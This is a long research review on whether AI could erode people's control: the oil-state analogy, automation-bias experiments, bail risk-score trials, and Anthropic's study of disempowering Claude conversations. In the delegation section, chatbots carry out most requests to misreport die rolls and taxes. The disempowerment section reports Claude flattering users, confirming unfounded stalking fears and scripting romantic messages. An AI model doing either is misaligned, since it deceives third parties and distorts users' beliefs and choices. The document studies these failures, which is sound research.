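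Other studies suggest that Norway was not just lucky. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Masi and colleagues (2024) found that income from natural resources weakens a state's ability to raise taxes, except where political institutions constrain the executive. In a sample of 100 developing countries, Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found that oil appears harmful when the analysis does not control for the institutions a country already had. Guyana began producing oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally changed its politics, though a few years is a short time to judge.

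Wealth may protect a country too. Ross models an imaginary country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. It loses 0.93 points on the ten-point scale if its income per person was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Both results are encouraging for rich democracies that might one day get their income from AI.

Norway is a weaker test than it seems, because its government has always needed Norwegians. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, and most of the rest depends on people working and spending. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but no country has tested whether they could survive for generations when hardly anyone's work mattered.

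### When states needed soldiers and schoolchildren

If governments neglect people they do not need, we should expect them to make concessions to people they do need. Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* that this is roughly how Europeans gained many of their rights. Rulers needed men, money and supplies to fight wars. They could take some of these by force, but people hid their goods, rioted and deserted, so bargaining was often easier. Rulers granted assemblies, courts and other protections in return, many of which outlasted the wars. From the late eighteenth century, states increasingly replaced hired foreign troops with mass armies of their own citizens, who could demand more than the foreign troops had.

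Swedish campaigners put the argument in a slogan, "one man, one rifle, one vote". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and approved votes for nearly all men in 1909. Britain began conscripting men in 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Japan introduced compulsory schooling in 1872 and conscription in 1873, but did not let all adult men vote until 1925.

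Schooling is easier to measure than bargaining power. In *Education and Military Rivalry* (2019), the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied European countries over about 150 years and a larger group of countries since the Second World War. Countries invested more in education when they faced military threats, which is consistent with Tilly's argument. Democratic institutions were associated with less investment in education, although democracies responded more strongly to threats. A government that needs literate soldiers has a reason to teach them to read, but it can do so without giving them a say in how they are governed.

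Being needed can even make people less free. After the Black Death, labour was scarce across much of Europe. In England, wages rose and serfdom gradually disappeared, but in large parts of eastern Europe, landlords over the following centuries tied peasants to the land because they needed their labour. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse, by leaving, hiding or acting together. Peasants who could do none of these were mere instruments, even though their landlords depended on them.

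Rights can also survive the need that helped create them. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and France phased out conscription by 2001, and neither took the vote from the young men it no longer called up. Those men still worked and paid taxes, so these cases don't show what would happen if the state needed nothing from them. But they count against the idea that each loss of usefulness brings a matching loss of rights. Voters can use the vote to defend rights they already have, which is easier than winning rights without it.

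### From oil to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory of the rentier state to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. In their view, AGI would remove the first reason. Like oil, it needs enormous investment, and the few organisations that controlled it could earn money from it without relying on most people's work.

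The consequences would reach jobs that machines never took over. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, for example, but Drago and Laine point out that someone has to pay for the school. A government funds schools partly because educated people later pay more tax, and it would lose that reason if nobody's work earned anything. Drago and Laine suggest checking government accounts to see whether states are coming to depend on taxes from AI companies as oil states depend on oil. The baseline for comparison is 2022, when corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue.

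This part of the comparison holds up well. A government that raises nine tenths of its revenue from a few companies can ignore a tax revolt as easily as one that raises it from oil. The evidence on oil also supports the worry about autocracies, where people would have no votes to fall back on.

People in resource-rich states can be dispensable and still live well. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear a revolt, as Oman's ruler did. Drago and Laine reply that such generosity is unstable, and that AI surveillance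 and cheap autonomous drones could remove that fear.

Comparing AI to oil understates the risk, partly because an oil state still needs people to run it. Iran spent much of its oil money on its military before 1979. But its oil workers went on strike in late 1978, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell. A government with automated oil fields and automated police would have had neither problem. Oil wells also run dry, and governments become more accountable when they do, whereas AI would presumably keep improving.

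In another respect, the comparison may be too pessimistic. Most oil states became rich before they had strong institutions, while the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, has had elections and independent courts for more than two centuries. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse, and they contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo. One reader of the series objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. I agree, but the studies of oil discoveries compare many more countries and support the same conclusion.

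Oil also makes no decisions, so a ruler it made rich still had to decide whom to tax, pay or arrest, and he could be persuaded or overthrown. AI could make such decisions on his behalf or replace him. We can therefore learn something from the history of oil about rulers who no longer need their people, but not about a system that no longer needs rulers, which is the possibility that most worries Kulveit and colleagues.

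A final difference is that a rentier state gets its money from foreign oil buyers, who rarely want a say in how it governs. A government funded mainly by taxes on domestic AI companies would depend on those companies, which could threaten to move or stop investing. On Tilly's account, rulers bargain with whoever has what they need. Kuwait's merchants lost influence when the ruler stopped needing their money, and the owners of AI companies would gain influence because the government would need theirs.

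## Experiments on whether people still decide when a machine advises them

A benefits official who approves a machine's recommendation may have checked it and agreed, or he may have signed it without thinking, and the file looks the same either way. Experimenters can tell these cases apart by deliberately making some of the advice wrong and comparing people who receive it with people who decide alone. If the official is deciding for himself, wrong advice should change few of his decisions.

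Psychologists have run tests of this kind since the 1990s, often with simulated cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch a set of gauges while tracking a target on a screen. Some students had a computer aid that announced most, but not all, of the events they had to respond to. Those students missed 41% of the events the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events, although both groups could see the gauges. Automation bias can cause these errors of omission, and also errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's recommendation even though the gauges contradict it.

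### Wrong answers from a chatbot

A cockpit aid only draws attention to a gauge, whereas a chatbot can supply a whole answer and reasons for it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone gives the arithmetic to a calculator but stays in charge of the problem.

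Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people tried seven such puzzles alone, and 238 others could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

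People opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. They followed the chatbot's answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The table gives the share of puzzles that people solved correctly in two of the experiments. The last two columns include puzzles for which they never opened the chat.

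| | No AI available | AI gives right answer | AI gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure makes people look more passive than they were, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give anyway. Those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on the puzzles where the chatbot would give it, but people saw the advice for only 53% of those puzzles. If they would otherwise have done as well as the people working alone, the advice changed about 27 answers per 100 consultations from right to wrong. Most of the others who followed it would probably have been wrong without it. Even so, losing more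 than a quarter of answers is a large effect for a single piece of bad advice.

The third experiment tested whether people would take more care if it paid. Of its 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. But they could also solve more puzzles by themselves, so they had more to lose. Wrong advice cost them 19 points relative to their unaided score, against 12 points in the other group. (The comparison is rough, since each person answered only one puzzle without AI.)

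In the second experiment, people given 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice about as often (72% of the time) as people with no time limit (75%). This is somewhat reassuring about overloaded officials, but a 30-second limit on a puzzle is very different from a year of having too many files.

Following the chatbot was also fairly sensible, because nobody had warned participants that it would be wrong so often, and a normal chatbot would have had no instructions to mislead them. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational if the system is usually better than the person. They infer a lack of scrutiny mainly from people's answers, so some of the people they counted as surrendering may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), adds that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a humanlike manner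 makes people surrender more.

### Judges and a risk score

Judges have more at stake than people solving puzzles, and more evidence to go on besides the machine's advice. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where court commissioners decide whether people who have just been arrested must pay cash bail to go home. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return to court. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the commissioner only if the case number was even.

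Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 early cases and found little overall effect. Commissioners released about 75% of people without bail whether or not they had seen the score, although seeing it changed some decisions in each direction. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen the score and 75.5% when they had. The score therefore shifted about six decisions in a hundred towards its recommendation, and commissioners who had seen it still went against it in about a quarter of cases.

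It is hard to tell whether the close calls were right. In one of them, PBS Wisconsin reports, a commissioner followed a recommendation in May 2018 to release a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. Two months later he appeared as promised, with no new crimes on his record, but in October he broke his promise. When a commissioner demands bail instead, nobody finds out what the person would have done without it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

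Random assignment avoids part of the problem, since researchers can compare the two whole groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score did not make commissioners more accurate. Using the score alone would have predicted missed court dates and violent crime less accurately than the commissioners did, mainly because it would have meant requiring bail from more people who didn't need it. So the commissioners seem to have been right, on the whole, to rely on their own judgment.

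Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report similar final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, for example, commissioners released 58% without bail when they did not have the score and 45% when they did. But 28% of people in the group with scores were arrested again before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that the score did not separate risky people from safe ones well, and that bail rarely changes behaviour. They estimate that bail would deter only about 5% of those arrested.

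A trial of the same score in Utah is a harder test because judges there decide from a paper file without meeting the person, much as the benefits official does. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases. Judges released 18% of people without cash bail when they had not seen the score and 24% when they had. The paper's figures imply that agreement with the recommendation rose from 42% to 48%, almost the same shift as in Dane County. Even when they had seen the score, Utah judges demanded bail or detention in 72% of the cases where it recommended release.

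This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who work from files will sign whatever the software recommends. But people who reject advice do not necessarily judge well. Judges may have to answer for releasing someone who then commits a crime, while a needless detention attracts little notice, which could explain much of their severity. In the analysis by Imai and colleagues, whether the score improved decisions in Utah depends on how much weight one gives to the harms of bail and of new crimes.

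Both trials may understate the score's influence. The same judges handled cases with and without it, so they could have learned its logic and applied it even when they had no score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how such design choices can distort estimates of how judges respond.

### Recruiters, lenders and a biased adviser

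European law requires human oversight of some AI systems, partly in the hope that people will catch discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how each professional saw 12 pairs of real applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Job applicants had done timed sums, and loan applicants had decided how much borrowed money to repay, so professionals earned more for good choices.

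About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

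The biased AI still changed the outcome. Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women, while those using the generic AI favoured men. They also discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Advice that people mostly ignore can still have a large effect. Suppose recruiters choosing between equally qualified men and women pick the woman 52% of the time, and an AI's grades reduce this to 47%. The AI has changed the result in only one case in twenty, so recruiters may not feel any loss of control. But the average has moved from favouring women to favouring men, because the AI pushes every recruiter in the same direction, while their individual differences partly cancel out. Whoever configured the software can therefore gain influence over the overall pattern even if people keep most of their influence over single cases.

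Interviews after the experiment suggest another reason why oversight failed. Professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own views of fairness, so even someone who notices discrimination may not think it is their job to stop it. They also wanted guidance on when to override the system. The experiment was an online exercise with unfamiliar grades and only a dozen choices, and a recruiter who used such a system daily might follow it more, or learn to correct it.

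### Handing over the dirty work

While the people in these experiments received advice, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who instruct a machine and let it act. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn up to 60 cents by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or passed the task to a simple program.

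Of the people who reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", and about half were honest when they chose example data to train the program. When people set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate the reporting, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same.

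Someone who turns the dial towards profit gets false reports without choosing any particular lie. She keeps control in the sense that the program does what she wants, but she decides less than someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6", and that seems to make cheating easier. The 15% figure should be read with caution, because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as a cheat.

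Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, so anyone who wanted full cheating had to ask for it. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 human agents and to chatbots. In the die-roll task and a similar one about tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The chatbots carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective remedy.

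This is experimental support for the argument that automation removes people who might refuse. The support is limited because the stakes were a few cents and nobody was ordering an atrocity. The compliance rates may also no longer hold, because developers have since replaced the chatbots tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with much stronger models. The findings about how people behave when using a dial are less likely to go out of date.

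### What deciding is worth to people

After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants in the later studies by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do it themselves in future. Most of those who had cheated said the same. That preference is surprisingly strong for a rather tedious task, but participants gave up nothing by stating it, and some may not have trusted the agents.

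Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much money people would give up to make a decision themselves. Students in Zurich could keep control of a project or hand the decision to another participant, whose interests differed from theirs. Each student stated the minimum effort the other person would have to promise before the student would hand over control. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive. The researchers then replaced each option with a lottery that had the same chances and payoffs but involved no decision, and asked what each lottery was worth to the student. If students cared only about money, they should have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the lottery that matched handing over control about 17% more, which means they had been giving up money to keep the decision.

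This counts against any view on which people care only about results. It also suggests a limit to how far people would hand decisions to AI, as long as its advantage is small. In the earlier example, the AI's decisions score 90 points, against 80 for a practised person and 40 for an unpractised one. Someone who valued control at 17% would keep it if she were practised, because the AI is only 12.5% better than her, but would give it up if she were unpractised, because the AI is then 125% better. Wanting to decide might therefore protect people's control only while they remain good at deciding. However, the students were dealing with a person. People may mind yielding to software less, because it has no interests of its own, or they may mind it more.

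### Skill after the help has gone

Krook predicts that people who let AI decide will lose the ability to decide for themselves. The most direct evidence on experienced professionals comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies. Four centres introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

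The study was not randomised. All the doctors were exposed to AI at about the same time, so changes in their patients or workload could also have contributed to the fall. With samples of this size, the true fall could plausibly be between about 1.5 and 10.5 points. A fall within three months could also reflect a habit rather than a lost skill. The doctors may have grown used to waiting for the AI's highlight and looked less carefully when it was missing, which they could perhaps correct in a week. Either explanation would account for the missed adenomas, but only a lost skill would make it hard for doctors to manage without the AI.

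A randomised trial can rule out changes in patients or workload as explanations for a result. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, nearly a thousand pupils in total, to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, but they scored 17% lower in an exam taken without AI straight afterwards. Pupils with the hint-giving chatbot scored 127% higher than those without AI in practice and about the same in the exam.

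So people can be worse at a task after AI is taken away, and the design of the AI makes a large difference. But the pupils had failed to learn something new, rather than lost a skill they already had. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also reports that generative AI reduced how much mathematics students retained, and that the effect varied by age and supervision. Calculators and spreadsheets, according to the paper, made students faster without such a decline, and it attributes the difference to cognitive surrender. A randomised trial on doctors would need to give some of them AI for months, take it away, and then keep measuring their performance to see whether it recovered.

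### When people override well

People override advice well when they reject wrong advice more often than right advice, so someone who rejects all advice overrides often but not well. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, people without a bonus or feedback rejected 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, a gap of 8 percentage points. People given both rejected 42% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones, a gap of 34 points. The professionals in the European experiment overrode the AI very often but were no more likely to do so when it was biased.

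Having their own evidence seems to help people a great deal in judging a machine's advice. Commissioners in Dane County had a police affidavit and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family, none of which went into the score. Child welfare experts in the United Kingdom have also corrected wrong algorithmic advice, according to an article in The Parliament Magazine. Someone solving a puzzle has no such separate evidence, so if she cannot solve it herself, she has no way to catch the chatbot's mistake. People with the same evidence also differ in how readily they follow wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

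Forming a view before seeing the advice also helps. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged cases from witness testimony. When the AI was wrong, those who gave a verdict first were closer to what the testimony indicated than those who saw the AI's assessment first. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first brought no clear benefit in the larger of the two experiments. This supports requiring benefits officials to decide some files before they see any recommendation, though an official with fifty files and time to study five could do this properly for only five.

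Feedback is less reliable. Shaw and Nave's experiment combined it with a bonus, so it is impossible to tell which made people more careful. The article in The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Outside a laboratory, feedback is often slow or absent. An official who wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals.

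When the AI is much better than the person, overriding it may do harm even when the person is careful. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that in several earlier face-matching studies, people with AI help never beat the AI working alone. In such tasks, keeping people in charge leads to more mistakes. Accuracy alone will not justify doing so, but it can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping someone able to notice when the AI fails.

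### Why one session cannot show a lasting loss of control

Most of these experiments took less than an hour, and the experimenters held participants' rights, skills and alternatives fixed. They promised participants the final say, and nobody lost a job or a licence for disagreeing. The experiments therefore did not test for a lasting loss of control, in which people lose some of those rights, skills or alternatives and cannot take a decision back even if they want to.

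Shaw and Nave's results contain a small sign that participants could still think for themselves, even though they may have surrendered to the chatbot on some puzzles. In the later experiments, each participant faced one puzzle, at a random point, without the chatbot. Those with no time limit or bonus solved it 47% and 42% of the time, about as often as the people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot.

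Over months, people might learn where an assistant fails and check it there, or they might stop checking because it is nearly always right. In Oberman's model of an adviser, influence builds up over many exchanges that each look harmless, so a test of one exchange would detect almost none of it. But a short experiment can also exaggerate the danger, because participants who meet a misleading chatbot for the first time have had no chance to learn to distrust it.

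The Dane County trial assigned cases for 30 months, long enough for habits to form. But commissioners had no score in about half of their cases, so they got practice at deciding without one throughout the trial. Officials at an agency that attached a recommendation to every file would not get that practice.

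## Records and surveys of how people hand decisions to AI assistants

Someone who asks an AI assistant what to write to her husband has more at stake than a volunteer solving puzzles, and she can use it every day for a year. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from about a week in December 2025. They wanted to find out how often these conversations could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt values that were not their own or act in ways they would not endorse.

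### Three ways to go wrong about a forest

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest.

An assistant might convince her that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there, which would distort her beliefs. Or she might know the facts but, under pressure she doesn't notice, adopt the view that economic needs should override the environment, which would distort her value judgment. Or she might understand the forest's condition and want to protect it, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her public comment. If she submits a comment that does not reflect her position, her action no longer fits her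 values.

An assistant could just as easily pressure a supporter of the development into opposing it. The definition therefore does not depend on what should happen to the forest, but applying it requires knowing what the person really values.

The study also leaves out people's power over institutions, because it is about their autonomy in particular situations. The cleaner who applied for a disability benefit might understand exactly why the agency refused her, judge the refusal by her own values, appeal, and lose. She would not count as situationally disempowered, although she had no effective influence. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the situational kind they measure.

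### How software read the conversations

The researchers worked from AI-generated ratings and summaries instead of reading the 1.5 million conversations themselves. A small AI model first discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three axes and described what the user and the assistant had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of word-for-word quotations.

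Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones on a test set and found that more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The results also contain some visible errors. For example, one rating meant to identify users who treat the AI as a superior also picked up many who made the AI call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

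A single conversation rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who has the potential to disempower a patient because he controls which drugs she can get and much of what she understands about her own health. Whether he does so depends on whether he acts in what the patient considers her own best interests.

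Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked for Anthropic, and Sharma designed and ran all the analysis. The other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, supervised it, and both had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Anthropic had an interest in finding little disempowerment, and Douglas and Duvenaud perhaps had an interest in finding some. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. However, other companies could use the published prompts to apply the same test to their own assistants.

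### How often it happens, and in which conversations

Anthropic gives the rates in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Between 0.9% and 1.9% of conversations therefore had moderate or severe potential on at least one axis, depending on how much the three groups overlap. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. This assumes the chatbot has the same users as Claude and behaves the same way, and they expect rates to vary substantially between providers.

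The rate varies widely with the subject of the conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential (nearer 9.5% in the chart in Anthropic's summary), as did 5% to 6% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations, the rate was close to zero. The low average therefore partly reflects how often people use Claude for programming. An assistant that behaved identically but gave mostly personal advice would have a much higher rate.

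In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, often over 50 to 100 exchanges. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis to send and told them when to send them, for example after waiting three or four hours. Users came back for the next message without learning to write their own. In another group, people described ordinary technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was stalking them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Claude most often distorted beliefs through flattering agreement with what the user already thought, and it rarely made things up outright.

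Anthropic emphasises in its summary that people sought these answers and voluntarily gave up their judgment. This is only partly convincing, because although users did ask "what should I do?", the company decides how its assistant responds, and the assistant could instead ask what the user wants to say. Some users were also in no state to choose freely. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and these conversations had greater potential for disempowerment.

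### Regret and approval

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found no such evidence of distorted value judgments.

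The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never return to say so. But the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that Claude increased the number of regretted messages. People also regret messages they wrote themselves or sent on a friend's advice. Some of the users who believed in conspiracies may have done so before they opened the chat.

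Regret is also an unreliable sign that someone has adopted a false belief. Most people who adopted one kept believing it, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result.

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, and this was true for all three. The share was below average where users showed signs of having acted or made value judgments against their own values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs.

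These ratings matter because developers often use people's preferences to train assistants. The ratings are consistent with Oberman's assumption that people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly, but they don't establish it, because people who already like an assistant may also hand more decisions to it.

Anthropic's own training seems to do less harm than training on raw ratings would. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then scored the answers with a preference model, a program that developers use in training to rate answers roughly as people would. Selecting the best-scoring answers made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

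### Whether it is becoming more common

Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than the others, so they go back further. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also became more common in the summer of 2025, then less common towards the end of the year.

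Sharma and colleagues say they cannot attribute the rise to any single cause. People may have become more comfortable discussing personal troubles with an AI, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took place over several months, so the release alone cannot explain it. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain it either, because rates also rose within those subjects.

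Better models could produce such a rise without any change in how people are treated. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about faulty answers. If a better model eliminates 300 of the complaints, the same 50 conversations make up about 7% of the total instead of 5%. Anthropic's summary states at one point that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations "is increasing over time", but the evidence supports this only for conversations that users chose to rate.

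### Losing a skill without losing control

Sharma and colleagues argue that deskilling disempowers people only if they need the lost skill to perceive the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. In their view, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered if she has GPS, because she can still get where she wants to go.

This is sensible for judging outcomes, but autonomy is a capacity. If an assistant always chose what a woman would have chosen herself, she would not count as disempowered, even if she could no longer choose without it. Krook worries about people in exactly her position. The exception for essential skills may cover more than the example suggests, since it includes the ability to notice when advice doesn't suit her. An analysis of single conversations would probably miss the loss of that ability.

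### Handing over whole tasks

Most delegation to assistants is more mundane than asking for moral guidance. Anthropic tracks it in the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the index, a conversation counts as "automated" if the user gives Claude a task with little further input, or only passes back corrections. It counts as "augmented" if the user and Claude work on the task together or the user is trying to learn something.

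The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. In November 2025, however, Anthropic classed 45% of conversations as automated, four percentage points fewer than in the previous report, and 52% as augmented. By February 2026 the augmented share was 53%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. People who use the chat assistant have therefore not steadily handed over more to it.

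But the chat figures miss some of the heaviest delegation, because programmers have been moving to Claude Code, an agent (a system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself). In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compares how much people leave to Claude's judgment in each product, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the difference arose because people left more to Claude's judgment on the same kinds of task. For example, producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

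A blog post written from one prompt may still match what its author wanted, but she has had twelve fewer chances to notice if it doesn't. The product's design seems to influence how many of those chances people take. Even with the same model, users left more to Claude in Claude Code sessions. Some of this difference could be self-selection, since people who want to delegate may choose the product that makes it easy.

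The same report has evidence that people stay involved where the work is valuable. In conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks. They may have learned to collaborate, or people who already collaborated may have been more likely to keep using Claude.

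### From approving each step to interrupting

Under its original default settings, Claude Code asked for permission before each action. A February 2026 Anthropic study examined how users' oversight of the agent changes with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let the agent take every action without asking in roughly 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, the figure was more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners.

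These users have moved from approving recommendations to holding a veto, as the benefits official did when the software began to decide unless he objected. They may interrupt more because they watch the agent closely and step in when it matters. But someone who approves every step can stop the agent by saying no, so she has less need to interrupt, and the interruption rate alone cannot show who supervises better.

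Long unsupervised runs were still rare in that study. The typical run lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests people had been giving the agent less freedom than it could already handle.

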